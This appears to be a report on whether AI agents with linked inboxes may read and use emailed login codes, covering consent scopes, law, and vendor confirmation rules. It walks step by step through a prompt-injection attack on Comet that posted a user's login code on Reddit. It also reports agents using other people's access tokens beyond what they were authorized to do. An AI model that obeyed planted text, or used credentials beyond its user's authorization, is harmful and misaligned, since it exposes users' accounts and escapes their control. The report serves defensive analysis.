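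However, McAteer's example supports saved sessions more than reading codes. He signed in once himself, and the bot used the saved session after that. Being able to fetch a code helps the agent only when a login comes up while the user is away, for instance when a session expires overnight in the middle of a job.

For the parcel, the argument holds even then. The user chose the courier, the errand can't go ahead without a login, and a wrong delivery date is easy to correct. But an argument based on the errand justifies only what the errand requires. Moving a parcel requires one login at one site, not resetting a password at another or staying signed in to the courier for a month afterwards. With Circle's spending limit, the same argument counts against letting the agent read the code. A user who caps an agent at $100 a month has asked for an agent that can't spend more, and one that can read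 the code for raising the cap could get around that limit.

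## What the user agrees to by linking an inbox

Before an agent can fetch the courier's login code, the user has to link the inbox. If they do this through a connector, the consent page from Google or Microsoft lists what the application can do with the mailbox. The page doesn't cover the user's accounts at other companies, although emailed codes can open them.

### Gmail's permission levels

A developer who wants access to Gmail chooses from a fixed list of scopes, which Google describes in a sentence each. These matter most for an agent:

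| Scope | What the application can do | Does it expose emailed codes? |
|---|---|---|
| gmail.send | Send email | No |
| gmail.metadata | See labels and headers, but not the body of a message | Yes, if the code is in the subject line |
| gmail.readonly | View messages and settings | Yes |
| gmail.modify | Read, compose and send email, but not delete it permanently at once | Yes |
| mail.google.com | All of the above, plus immediate permanent deletion | Yes |

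The access levels set what an application may do with the mail, but each one covers all of the user's messages. A user can't grant access only to emails from couriers, or to everything except login codes. Even the metadata level includes subject lines, where many services put the code.

Google also has narrower scopes that let an add-on view messages only when the user interacts with it. An assistant built this way could read a code after the user opened it in Gmail. The user would then know about each login, but the assistant couldn't read codes overnight while the user was asleep.

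### Linking Gmail to an agent

ChatGPT requests the gmail.modify permission, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT connects two Google accounts, write access included* (2026). Someone who links Gmail only to look up tracking numbers therefore also gives ChatGPT the technical ability to send mail.

OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes settings, ranging from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions", that control how ChatGPT uses its access without changing the Google grant. Under "Allow read actions", ChatGPT reads without asking but asks before making changes. Looking up a login code counts as reading, and typing it into the courier's page happens in the browser, which the settings for connected apps may not cover. A cautious user who chooses this option may therefore not have ruled out a login. Whether the user is told about the login depends on OpenAI's separate rules for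 login codes.

Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* notes that Google's consent screen mentions sending email, but says Claude asks for approval before it sends anything, unless an organization's settings allow otherwise. Anthropic also promises that Claude retrieves only "the minimum information needed" for a request. This limits how much Claude reads, but not the purposes it reads for. If a request requires logging in to an account, the minimum arguably includes the login code.

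A connector's abilities may also change after the user has linked it. In July 2026, Anthropic still described its Gmail connector as read-only. Tom's Guide then reported in *Claude can now send Gmail emails* that an update allowed the connector to send, reply to and forward emails. If an agent's maker already holds a broad grant from Google, it can add abilities that the grant covers without sending the user back to the consent screen.

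xAI requests gmail.modify for Grok only when the user has turned on tools that write. Like Muse's choice between reading and sending, this is a sensible way to prevent unwanted emails, but it does nothing about login codes. The read-only level is enough for Grok Bot to use them.

### Microsoft's permissions

Microsoft divides mail access in much the same way. *Connect Your Microsoft Account*, a help page for an email agent, lists Mail.Read for reading, Mail.Send for sending and Mail.ReadWrite for managing drafts. Its description of Mail.ReadWrite is incomplete, since that level also lets an application change and delete existing messages. Microsoft also offers a narrower level, Mail.ReadBasic, which leaves out message bodies and previews but includes subject lines. None of these levels excludes login codes.

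Users may misread even plain descriptions. In March 2026, someone linking Gmail to Outlook saw a box marked "Read, compose, send, and permanently delete all your email from Gmail." In *When connecting Outlook to Gmail get 'Select what Microsoft apps & services can access...'*, Mac_147 (2026) asked whether ticking it would delete all their mail, and whether the message came from Microsoft or Google. This is only one user, but the confusion is reasonable, because they wanted to know what the software would do and the box described only what it could do. Someone who links an inbox to an agent has the same problem with login codes, but the box gives them no reason to ask about the codes.

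### Filters that hide codes

Google and Microsoft offer no email permission that excludes login codes, so the agent's maker or someone else has to filter them out. Meta announced such a filter for Muse's mail connector. OpenAI and Anthropic describe nothing similar in their instructions for linking Gmail.

Users can also put their own filter between the mailbox and the agent. AgentCloak, a small service, holds the mailbox credentials itself and passes on only what its rules allow. It can block password resets, two-factor codes and login alerts as one category, and bank statements and tax documents as another. The agent can search, read and draft, but it can't send or delete. Users must either trust another company with the inbox or run the software themselves.

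It is hard for a filter to hide login codes without also hiding other codes. A courier's email may contain a PIN for a parcel locker, which the user may well want the agent to find. A filter loosened to keep that PIN could also let through a login code with unusual wording.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), like H Company, gives its agent the login codes but not the rest of the mail. Its Security Agent tests customers' applications by attacking them, and some of those applications email a code at login. AWS gives the agent a unique forwarding address for each login, and the customer sets up a rule in their own mailbox that sends only the login emails there (AWS, 2026). AWS stores no password for the mailbox. A consumer agent could work this way too, with a rule that forwards only the courier's codes. The user would then have agreed to let the agent read one company's codes and no other mail.

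### Does permission to read include permission to use?

A user who links an ordinary inbox has allowed the agent to read it, and the agent's maker has to work out what that permission implies. For example, the user may ask for an errand that requires a login, and the login code may be in the linked inbox.

The case for using the code starts from the user's wishes, since the user owns both accounts and has set a task that requires a login. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, a person acting for someone else has authority to take steps that are necessary or incidental to the job, as they reasonably understand the other person's wishes. People don't expect an assistant to ask permission for every routine step.

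Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, develop a related idea for AI agents. They define a delegation right as an account holder's authority to have an automated proxy do what the account holder may already do. The agent gains no rights of its own. If the user may sign in and move the parcel, the remaining choice is whether to do it by hand or through software. (Whether the courier must also agree is a separate dispute.)

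But Zhang and Xu attach conditions that make their argument less helpful to an agent that fetches codes unasked. The user must have authorized the proxy and must be able to revoke that authority and limit its scope. They also exclude automation that gets around authentication. The right they argue for concerns what the holder of an existing account may do there. Linking the inbox delegates the reading of mail, but it does not by itself show that the user has also delegated the courier account.

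The case against treating a linked inbox as permission to use login codes is that reading a message and signing in to an account are different acts with different consequences. Someone who asks a neighbour to open their post while they are away hasn't agreed to let the neighbour use a new bank card that arrives in it. NHIMG's *Identity-aware Claude agents still depend on scoped authorization* applies the same reasoning within email. It argues that reading, drafting and sending aren't equivalent, even when one prompt triggers all three, and that a single consent at the start is too blunt for work with several stages. Logging in to another company's website differs from reading an email even more than drafting a reply does.

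The courier also sent the code to a particular person for a particular purpose, and many such emails warn the recipient not to share the code. The warning is weaker evidence against using an agent than it looks, because services wrote it mainly to protect people from fraudsters who phone them and talk them into reading out a code. An agent that types the code into the courier's own page is putting it where the courier wanted it, and users can decide to ignore advice meant for their protection. However, the code passes through the agent maker's systems, so another company does receive it. MultiMail's *Authentication Emails That Don't Break Login Flows* contains a sample email that includes "Do not share this code" in the plain-text version but not in the formatted version that most people would see, so an agent reading the plain text could get a warning that its user never saw.

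Linking an inbox doesn't by itself authorize an agent to log in anywhere, but an instruction given later might. Both sides of the debate can be right because they are partly answering different questions. Those who say the user has authorized the login rely almost entirely on the task the user assigns, while those who disagree rely on the permission given when linking the inbox.

### Three errands with the same permission

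If the instruction matters this much, what the user has agreed to should depend on its wording, even when the scope stays the same. Suppose a user has given an agent read access to Gmail and might ask it for any of three things.

A user who tells an agent "Log in and move my delivery" has asked for a login and said what it is for. If they know that the agent can search their inbox, it seems fair to read the request as permission to use the code the courier emails. They might still have expected to type the code themselves, so the agent's maker should have explained beforehand how the agent handles codes. The instruction covers only this one login.

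Suppose a user tells an agent, "Find out when my parcel comes." The dispatch email or a public tracking page will often have the answer, but the courier may show the delivery window only to customers who have signed in. The user wants the answer, which is some reason for the agent to sign in. But signing in would open an account that contains addresses and delivery settings, just to save the user a small effort. The agent can instead report what the email says and offer to log in for the rest. Permission to read the inbox doesn't cover the login in this case, because the user asked for information and never mentioned the account.

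When a user asks an agent to "summarize my inbox," it will probably come across login codes, and it has no reason to use any of them. It might usefully mention an unexpected code from the bank, but it should leave the digits out of the summary.

The errands also differ in who caused the email to be sent. In the first, the agent pressed "Send code" for a login the user had requested. In the third, the codes were already in the inbox, and each belongs to a login that somebody else started. An agent would avoid the worst mistakes if it used only codes it had triggered, for logins the user asked for. Triggering the code isn't sufficient on its own, because an agent could start a login nobody wanted and then collect the code, but requiring it does exclude every code that just happens to be in the mailbox.

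### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy helps explain why the same mailbox permission can be acceptable in one case and not in another. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and the book *Privacy in Context* (2010), she argues that privacy depends on whether information moves according to the norms of the setting in which it was shared, not on whether it stays secret. People often share sensitive information with doctors, banks and friends, and they expect those norms to be followed. A doctor can properly pass a patient's diagnosis to a specialist, but sending it to the patient's employer breaks the norms of medicine, even if the diagnosis is accurate.

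Nissenbaum describes a flow of information by who sends it, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is sent, which she calls the transmission principle. A change in any of the five can turn an acceptable flow into a violation.

When a courier emails a login code, the courier is the sender, and the account holder is both the recipient and the person concerned. The code is a short-lived secret, sent on the understanding that the recipient will enter it on the login page and give it to nobody else. The terms for sharing a delivery date in the same mailbox are much looser, and people tell neighbours and colleagues when a parcel is due. Gmail's permission system treats both simply as messages, but a mailbox holds correspondence from many settings, and the norms of each setting still apply after the messages arrive.

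When an agent uses the code, the agent and its maker's servers receive the secret as well as the user. The terms also change, from "enter this yourself" to "let software enter this for you". On Nissenbaum's account, such a departure from established norms counts against the practice but doesn't settle whether it is acceptable. A new flow of information can be justified if it serves the purposes of the setting at least as well as the old one did. A login is supposed to keep an account under its holder's control. If the user asked the agent to log in, the agent returns the code to the company that issued it, and the holder still decides what happens to the account. But if the user asked for a summary, using the code would put the account at risk with no benefit to the user.

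Contextual integrity is difficult to apply here for two reasons. It relies on established norms, and people have had little time to form any about agents and login codes. It also fits reading mail better than using a code, which reveals almost nothing about its owner but is dangerous because it gives access to an account. The theory still gives a good reason not to treat the whole inbox as one permission, but deciding whether to allow a login also requires considering what someone could do inside the account.

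### What Google requires of the agent's maker

Google's rules are stricter than its consent screen. The *Google Workspace user data and developer policy* allows access to Gmail only for approved kinds of application, including email clients, backup tools, productivity features such as AI summaries, and services that use emails to track flights or deliveries. Summarizing an inbox or checking when a parcel will arrive fits easily, but logging in to the courier's website is harder to classify because it uses the mail to act on another service. The policy does not list login codes among either the approved or the prohibited uses, so a developer could argue that it is offering a productivity feature.

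The disclosure rules are clearer. Immediately before asking for consent, a developer must explain what data it will use and how, and it cannot leave this explanation to a privacy policy. If it will use the data for a second purpose, it must disclose both. For example, a developer that asks people to link Gmail for summaries, and then uses their login codes to sign in to other sites, would have to mention the logins in its request.

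Google also limits the use of mail data to features that are "visible and prominent" in the application, which is hard to reconcile with fetching codes silently. It tells developers to request access in context, for example by having users confirm each use of an agent's tools, and forbids requesting permissions for features that don't exist yet. In its more general *API Services User Data Policy*, Google requires new consent before developers use data for a purpose they didn't disclose.

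These rules apply to developers who use Google's programming interfaces. An agent that opens Gmail in a signed-in browser doesn't need those interfaces, so the rules probably don't cover it, even though it reads the same messages.

### Purpose and consent under the GDPR

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies if the agent's maker serves people in the EU, no matter how the agent gets access to the mail. A user who handles data for purely personal purposes is exempt, but the company that runs the agent is not.

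The GDPR allows a company to collect personal data only for specified and explicit purposes, and not to process it further in ways incompatible with them. To judge compatibility, the company must consider how closely the purposes are linked, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is and how the new use could affect the person. If an agent's maker collected mail to summarize it, all four factors weigh against using a code from that mail to open a shop account.

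A maker that relies on consent must ensure that it is freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. If the maker has several purposes, the consent must cover each of them. A click on Google's "Allow" button shows that the user agreed to let an application read and send mail. Because the screen doesn't mention logins, the click is poor evidence of specific, informed consent to them.

A company may also process data without consent if the processing is necessary to perform a contract with the user. An agent's maker could argue that the agent needed the code to complete a task the user requested. European data protection authorities interpret necessity narrowly. Under their guidelines on online services, processing isn't necessary if a realistic, less intrusive alternative exists. Letting the user type the code is such an alternative, at least when the user is available. The maker's argument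 is strongest when the user explicitly asked for an agent that logs in unattended, but in that case the maker could easily have obtained clear consent too.

The user can't consent on behalf of other people whose messages are in the inbox, such as friends and colleagues. The agent's maker therefore needs another legal basis for handling their data and must limit the agent's reading to what the task requires. A search that returns only the courier's latest email is much easier to justify than one that returns a week of correspondence.

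### Access, use and lasting access

Much of the confusion about linked inboxes comes from treating one click as agreement to three things: letting an agent open the mailbox, letting it use a code found there to enter another account, and letting either kind of access continue. A user who wants email summaries may want the agent to read the mailbox but not to log in to other accounts. Another user may want the agent to log in without opening the mailbox, as with AWS's forwarded codes.

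The consent screens described above cover access to the inbox, while Dot's prompt covers use because it appears when a login needs a code. Lasting access is the easiest thing to agree to without noticing, since it often comes with something else. A Google grant normally continues until someone withdraws it, regardless of the task the user had in mind when linking the account.

Event-triggered tasks can keep acting long after the user sets them up. OpenAI tells users to stop a task that responds to new email by pausing or deleting it, or by disconnecting Gmail. Suppose a user writes in September, "Whenever the courier emails me, sort out the delivery." If the agent may use emailed codes, that instruction could lead to a login in December, after the user has forgotten it. The user agreed to a lasting task, but whether they also agreed to a series of logins depends on what they meant by "sort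 out".

Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, and OpenAI lets users disconnect Gmail at any time in the settings. Disconnecting stops further access to the mailbox but doesn't remove existing conversations, saved memories, or saved sessions at other websites, which the user has to remove separately. Changing a permission from "Allow all actions" to "Always ask" leaves the Google connection in place.

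Soon after Dot gained the ability to use emailed codes, one user asked whether "always allow" could apply to a single website and account instead of every login, according to 字母榜. Without such a limit, a person who taps "always allow" while changing a parcel delivery also agrees in advance to logins at their pharmacy, their energy supplier and any other site that emails a code.

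## When an agent should stop and ask

A user who taps "always allow" approves every later login in advance. If the agent instead asks before reading each code, the user may soon start approving requests without reading them. Companies that make agents have published rules on when an agent should pause, but they wrote most of them for purchases, payments and sent messages, and few mention login codes.

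### What OpenAI and Anthropic require

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, requires a "scope of autonomy" that the agent and the user both understand. The scope covers what the agent may try to do, when it must pause, and which side effects are acceptable, including the money it spends and the data or access it needs. An agent that can't finish the job within the scope has to tell the user and get approval, even if the extra step seems to be in the user's interest. Each scope also needs a time limit, after which the agent stops until the user confirms a new one.

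It is unclear whether a request to move a parcel covers using the courier's login code. OpenAI counts "expanding permissions to systems or data" as a side effect to keep small, which favours asking. But it also tells the model to assume users want what a reasonable person would want and to avoid trivial questions. The rules on autonomy don't mention login codes, so the model has to decide whether to ask.

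The same document forbids OpenAI's models to accumulate credentials as a goal of their own, but allows them to consider such things where that strictly serves the user's instructions. The ban therefore wouldn't stop an agent from fetching a code to move the parcel. In March 2026, OpenAI still expected agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling their effects on the real world.

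OpenAI's rules for the ChatGPT cloud browser are more definite because they leave typing the code to the user. Users can also choose whether ChatGPT asks before visiting each new site, checks the address itself and asks only if something looks unsafe, or visits any site without asking, which OpenAI advises against. Even with permission to visit a site, ChatGPT must separately ask for confirmation before consequential actions, including "account" commitments. OpenAI doesn't define that term, but it could cover opening an account or changing its settings. Among OpenAI's products, only Dot has a prompt specifically for emailed codes.

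Anthropic gives Claude general guidance in a constitution that it uses in training. In the 2026 version, Anthropic acknowledges that waiting for a person can take a lot of time on a long task. It encourages Claude to reduce the delay, for instance by asking a question and continuing with other work, or by making choices that are easy to reverse. It says a pause is most likely to be worthwhile just before a destructive action. Logging in to a courier's site destroys nothing, so on this point alone Claude could reasonably go ahead. But Anthropic also expects Claude to stay within what the user has asked for and authorized, so the decision still depends on what the user authorized, which is disputed.

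For the browser extension Claude in Chrome, Anthropic has written specific rules. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* offers three modes:

- **Manually approve:** Claude asks before each action.
- **Automatically approve:** Claude screens its own actions, blocks those it judges unsafe and asks only when needed. This is the default in the newer version of the side panel.
- **Skip all approvals:** Claude doesn't pause to ask, and nothing checks its actions automatically.

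In every mode, Claude needs explicit permission to enter potentially sensitive information into a website, grant an authorization or change permission settings. It may not make purchases or create accounts at all. If Instinct opened a new account when it booked a table through Resy, Claude in Chrome would have had to leave that step to the user.

A login code is surely sensitive information while it still works, although Anthropic doesn't list it as an example. If it counts as sensitive, Claude has to ask before typing the courier's code, even on a site where the user has chosen "Always allow". But the rule applies to typing, so Claude might search the mail for the code before asking the user.

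Anthropic's help pages conflict on whether Claude may enter sensitive data. The permissions guide allows it once the user agrees, but *Use Claude in Chrome safely* lists "inputting sensitive data" among the things Claude is prohibited from doing, with no exception for consent. Depending on which page applies, Claude would either ask before entering a login code or refuse to enter it. The safety page mentions one-time codes only in connection with 1Password. Anthropic also holds users responsible for everything Claude does in the browser on their behalf, which is harder to justify for a login the user was never told about.

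### Checks outside the model

The rules above often rely on the model to recognize when it should ask. Google and Meta have added separate checks on the model's proposed actions.

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Google's safeguards for its browser agent. After the main model chooses an action, a second model checks whether the action serves the user's goal. The second model sees a description of the action but not the webpage's text, which makes it harder for a misleading page to influence it. Chrome also asks the user before the agent opens certain sensitive sites, such as banks, signs in with Google's password manager, buys something or sends a message. The sign-in rule mentions only the password manager, so its wording does not cover a site that relies only on an emailed code.

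Sheasha describes Muse's cloud computer as two separated areas. The agent works in one, along with the user's files and any programs it runs. Security software runs in the other, and full control of the agent's area gives no control over that software. Everything Muse sends to the outside world goes through Meta's check, Sentinel, which the agent can't override. Other models inspect the main model's inputs and outputs for threats such as planted instructions.

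According to the Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi, Sentinel halts money transfers, purchases and outgoing emails until the user approves them. This check applies even if Muse does not ask the user first. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reports that Meta's shopping rules likewise require separate approval for each purchase, even if the user has connected the shop and saved a card.

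Sentinel still has to recognize a step before it can halt it. A login with an emailed code is harder to recognize than a purchase because it is just six digits in a form, with no price or checkout page. The examples of what Sentinel halts don't include logins, perhaps because Meta expects its mail filter to keep codes from reaching Muse. For other steps, Meta relies on the model's judgment. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Meta designed its newer Muse Wonder models to check with users before "important actions" and recommends human confirmation before irreversible ones.

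A check on outgoing actions also does little to limit what an agent reads. Ma (2026), in *This seems like an extreme privacy violation*, retells a Meta employee's complaint that Muse reminded her to answer a message from her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. This is one anecdote, and she may have given Muse access without realizing it. But Muse hadn't bought or sent anything, so a rule about purchases and outgoing emails would not have applied. Similarly, an agent can find a login code in the inbox without triggering any rule about consequential actions.

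### How often agents ask

The *Operator System Card* (2025) reports how often Operator, OpenAI's first web agent, asked the user for confirmation when it should have. In a test of 607 tasks across 20 categories where a mistake could do harm, it asked 92% of the time on average. At that rate, an agent that should ask 50 times in a year would fail to do so about four times. OpenAI has since replaced Operator, and newer models may do better.

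In a smaller test in the same document, OpenAI gave 100 everyday tasks to a version of the model that didn't ask for confirmation, and it made 13 mistakes. Eight were easy to reverse within minutes. The other five were irreversible or potentially severe, and included an email sent to the wrong person and a medication reminder set for the wrong date.

The closest evidence on borrowed credentials comes from programming work. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes two incidents from internal use. In one, someone asked the model to make a change on GitHub, a code-sharing site, without giving it the credentials it needed. The model found another employee's access token and used it, although it was aware that the token wasn't meant for it. In the other, it found a token for the messaging service Slack, meant for a different tool, and used it to post a question from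 its user's account.

These cases resemble that of an agent that finds a login code in a linked inbox. The user wanted the task done, the agent could not proceed by the official route, and it had access to something that would let it continue. The incidents show that this behaviour can happen, but Anthropic gives no rate, so they don't show that it is common. The comparison is also imperfect because the GitHub token belonged to somebody else, while the courier sends its code to the user who asked for the errand.

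Anthropic later tested whether a second model could catch such steps. *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes a safety check that replaces most of the questions Anthropic's programming agent asks the user. In a test on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user authorized, the check missed 17%, or about nine. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. A check like this is much better than nothing for people who would otherwise turn off all questions, but it's a poor substitute for reading each question carefully, which few people do.

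None of these tests measured how often a consumer agent reads a login code without asking. The closest is the work from Cornell Tech and Yale, which found that some agents with inbox access could confirm changes that a person was meant to confirm. It shows what agents can do with a code when a task leads them to it. To learn how its own product behaves, a company would have to run it on everyday tasks and count how often it reads a code without asking.

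### What repeated questions cost

People stop reading questions that they see often. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 308 Android users online and observed another 25 in a laboratory. At the time, Android phones listed an app's permissions before every installation. Only 17% of each group paid attention to the list, and 3% of those surveyed online could correctly answer all three questions about what the permissions meant.

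People heed many browser warnings, and design makes a large difference. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings shown in Chrome and Firefox. People clicked through fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malicious software and phishing. They clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about faulty security certificates, compared with 33% of Firefox's. Chrome's figure is probably higher partly because certificate warnings often appear on harmless sites, so people learn that clicking through is safe.

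Users would also learn to approve questions about logins automatically. If an agent asks only about logins that the user's errands require, the right answer is nearly always yes. After thirty harmless questions about couriers and shops, the user may well approve the thirty-first, about a password reset, just as quickly. OpenAI warns that constant confirmations for trivial actions "could habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests".

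*Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Anthropic's programming agent approve 93% of its permission requests. Careful users would do the same if 93% of the requests were sensible, so the figure doesn't prove that users aren't reading them. But someone who almost always answers yes has little reason to keep checking.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows that as people gain experience with the same tool, they let it run without approvals more often, from about 20% of sessions among new users to more than 40% among experienced users. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to replace approving each step with watching and stepping in. This is sensible for a programmer sitting at the screen, but it doesn't work for someone whose agent logs in to a courier's site while they are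 asleep.

Asking also takes time, and a login code can expire while the agent waits for an answer. Suppose the agent presses "Send code", finds the email and only then asks whether it may use the code. If the user answers after half an hour, the code has probably expired and the agent must request another. The agent could avoid this by asking before it requests the code. Asking when the user gives the instruction is better still, because the user is looking at the screen then and the agent can usually predict that the task will require a login.

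### Four rules applied to four cases

An agent's maker could have it ask before every login, ask once per site, ask only before opening a new account or changing a setting, or act and report afterwards. The table shows how each rule works in four cases.

| Rule | Parcel site | Shop with a stored card | Bank | Password reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask every time | Safe, but users soon stop reading | Safe, but tiresome for checking orders | Suitable | Suitable |
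| Ask once per site | Suitable if limited to deliveries | Suitable for logging in, too broad for buying | Too broad | Too broad |
| Ask only for new accounts and changed settings | User doesn't hear about the login | Misses purchases | Misses transfers and the reading of statements | Catches it |
| Act and report afterwards | Acceptable after a clear instruction | Too late for some orders | Too late for most transfers | Too late |

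At the parcel site, the user has requested the task and little can go wrong. Asking the first time is still useful because the user learns that the agent can read login codes and is about to use one. Asking again for every parcel adds almost nothing. If an agent logs in to ten such sites four times a month each, asking every time produces 40 questions a month, while asking once per site produces ten in the first month and none after that.

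Asking only once is a weak safeguard because circumstances can change after the user agrees. For years, phones have let an app ask the first time it wants the camera or the user's location, then saved the answer. Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017), in *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, studied 131 Android users and built software that predicted their privacy choices from the situation and their past answers. It was wrong 3.2% of the time, while asking once produced about four times as many errors. People who had allowed an app to use their location in one situation didn't always want to allow it in another. Likewise, a user who lets an agent sign in to move a parcel hasn't necessarily agreed to let it change the saved address later. A permission that covers only deliveries and expires after a few months would avoid most of these problems.

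An agent needs separate permissions to log in to a shop with a stored card and to buy things there. Logging in to check an order is much like logging in to the parcel site, but the same session lets the agent make purchases. If the agent follows Meta's rule of asking before each purchase, asking once about logins seems reasonable. The purchase rule works best if software outside the model enforces it. If the model alone decides when to ask, it could lose track of the rule and charge the card without permission.

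With a bank, even reading can do harm. The rule about new accounts and changed settings would let an agent sign in and read a year of statements without asking. It wouldn't cover transfers either, since a transfer isn't a setting. Asking at each bank login is worth the trouble because these logins are rarer than parcel deliveries and mistakes there do far more harm. Anthropic has Claude in Chrome ask before it opens financial sites and strongly advises against using it to manage financial accounts. In 2025, OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse bank transfers. A question at login wouldn't have helped Shane Mac, though, because he wanted his agent to read his bank balance. The agent should have asked before it posted the balance to Slack.

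Password resets are the clearest case in which an agent should ask every time, on any site. A user who has agreed to a login hasn't agreed to change the password, and telling them afterwards is too late to prevent it. Even if the user says "I've forgotten my password, sort it out", the agent should first say which account it will reset and where it will keep the new password.

The rules can be combined. An agent could ask once per site before using emailed codes for low-risk logins, and every time before a bank login, a purchase, a new account, a password reset or a change to security settings. It could also list every login in a report for the user to check later. The person with ten sites would get ten questions in the first month, then only occasional ones about higher-risk actions. The agent would need to tell a bank from a shop, which is usually easy, and a password reset from an ordinary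 login, which is sometimes harder because both begin with an emailed code. It should ask the user whenever it is unsure which it is dealing with.

Some users will reasonably want fewer questions than this. A person who uses an agent for dozens of low-value accounts may prefer a weekly report to any questions. But users should have to choose that setting deliberately, because many people keep the default. Dot's "always allow" option gives users this choice, though it fits poorly with the time limit that OpenAI required for every scope in 2025.

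### What a useful question contains

When an agent asks for permission to log in, it should name the site, the account, the purpose and how long the access will last. "Allow the agent to continue?" is close to useless because it gives the user nothing to check. For the parcel, the agent could ask: "Sign in to the courier's website as anna@example.com, using a code from your Gmail, to move tomorrow's parcel to Thursday? I will sign out afterwards."

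When an agent asks permission to use a login code, it should show the site's web address, because a fake page can carry the real site's name and logo. It should also name the account, because many people have more than one, and a shared mailbox may receive codes for a partner or a parent. Finally, it should say that the code comes from the linked inbox, because the user may not have known when linking it that the agent could read codes there.

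Stating the login's purpose lets the user compare it with what they asked for. If they asked when a parcel would arrive and the agent's question mentions changing an address, something has gone wrong. The details have to be specific enough to reveal a mistake. When shopping, for example, someone who sees only the total will approve an order for the wrong shoe size because, as GeekRadar points out, the price can still be plausible.

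Makers most often leave out how long the access lasts, which may be the hardest part to state because each website sets its own limit. But the maker can control what happens to the saved session, either by having the agent sign out when it finishes or by deleting the cookie after a day. If neither happens, the maker should tell the user that the agent will stay signed in until the site ends the session, which could take weeks. A user who would allow one login might refuse to let the agent stay signed in that long.

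If the model writes the whole question to the user and has misinterpreted the task or been misled by a web page, its description of the login will contain the same error. Software outside the model can take the web address directly from the browser and the account name from the login form, so the model supplies only the purpose. OpenAI already does part of this with the login form in its cloud browser.

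One question can cover several steps if it is specific. In an example from the *Model Spec*, a user asks for a business trip to London, and the assistant replies with a plan to approve: the dates, the area for the hotel, a budget of $4,000, a deadline of 24 hours and the use of a saved travel account for all bookings. The user answers once instead of separately for the flights, the hotel and the transfers. OpenAI doesn't say what happens if the airline emails a login code halfway through. The plan could cover this with one more line naming the sites where the assistant may use emailed codes until the trip is booked.

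## How planted text turns inbox access against the user

An agent can send a login code to a stranger even if its maker is careful and its user asked for nothing unusual. The stranger only has to put text where the agent will read it, such as a product review, a shared document or an email.

Planted text can turn an agent against its user when the agent can reach private data, reads content from unvetted people, and can send data out. Varonis' *Phishing for Lobsters* (2026) explains that the software developer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". A web agent with a linked inbox usually meets all three conditions. The inbox itself meets the first two, because it holds private data and anyone who knows the address can write to it. Read-only access to the mail doesn't remove the danger, since the agent can still send a code out by typing it into a comment box or form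 on any website.

Removing any one of the three would stop this kind of theft, but ordinary errands need all three. To change a parcel delivery, the agent reads the dispatch email and the courier's website, then enters details there. The user's request, the emails and the webpages all reach the model as text. Developers label the sources and train models to treat them differently, but the model still has to judge which text to act on.

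### The confused deputy

In 1988, the programmer Norm Hardy described an accident with the same structure. A compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, had permission to write to a billing file. It also let each user name the file for its output. A user without permission to change the billing file gave that file's name, and the compiler overwrote it. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) uses this example to analyse browser agents.

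The compiler needed its permission, and users needed to name their output files. The mistake was using the compiler's permission to write to a file the user had named, without checking that the permission was meant for that file. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy.

Websites have long dealt with a similar attack called cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page makes the browser send a request to another site, such as a bank, with the user's cookies attached. Sites defend themselves by accepting only requests that come from a form they issued. That defence doesn't help against a misled agent, which opens the genuine form and submits it just as the user would.

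A user who links an inbox gives the agent permission to read login codes. An attacker can then use a planted comment to control which account the agent logs in to and where it sends the code. This is possible when the agent doesn't check whether the user's request called for the login or whether the code is going back to the site that sent it.

### How Comet posted a login code on Reddit

Researchers at Brave, which makes a web browser, demonstrated this in July 2025 on Comet, the AI browser from Perplexity. Brave was building a competing agent and had a commercial interest in the comparison, but it published the steps. According to Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, they were:

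1. A user opened a Reddit thread and clicked Comet's button for summarizing the page. One comment contained instructions hidden behind a spoiler tag.
2. Comet followed them to the user's Perplexity account page and read the email address there.
3. It started a new login with that address, so Perplexity emailed a one-time code.
4. It opened Gmail, where the user was already signed in, and read the code.
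5. It replied to the Reddit comment with the address and the code, which was all an attacker needed to take over the Perplexity account.

The user did nothing after the first click. Browsers normally stop a script on one site from reading pages on another, but Comet could carry information between sites because it was using the browser as the user would. A rule that a code may go only to the site that issued it would have stopped the last step. Limiting the agent to codes it had triggered would not have helped, because Comet triggered this one.

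Perplexity made a first fix two days after Brave's report of 25 July, but Brave found it incomplete the next day. A test on 13 August suggested that the problem was gone, and Brave published its findings on 20 August. It then added a correction, because further testing had shown that Perplexity still hadn't fully dealt with this kind of attack. These events concern Comet as it was in 2025, so they are weak evidence about the current product.

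Chaikin and Sahib recommended that browsers keep the user's instructions apart from page content, check each proposed action against the user's request, require the user's involvement in sensitive steps, and separate agent browsing from ordinary browsing. A later page on Sahib's website, *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, reports that Brave has since disclosed several more such attacks and that OpenAI adopted some of the recommendations in its Atlas browser.

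OpenAI warned of much the same attack, in which a malicious comment sends ChatGPT agent to Gmail for a password reset code. On the same help page, OpenAI advised users against open-ended requests such as "Check my email and handle everything." This is good advice because a vague request gives the agent little to check a suspicious step against. The product also monitored for injections and required supervision on certain sites, but OpenAI acknowledged that these measures didn't eliminate the risk.

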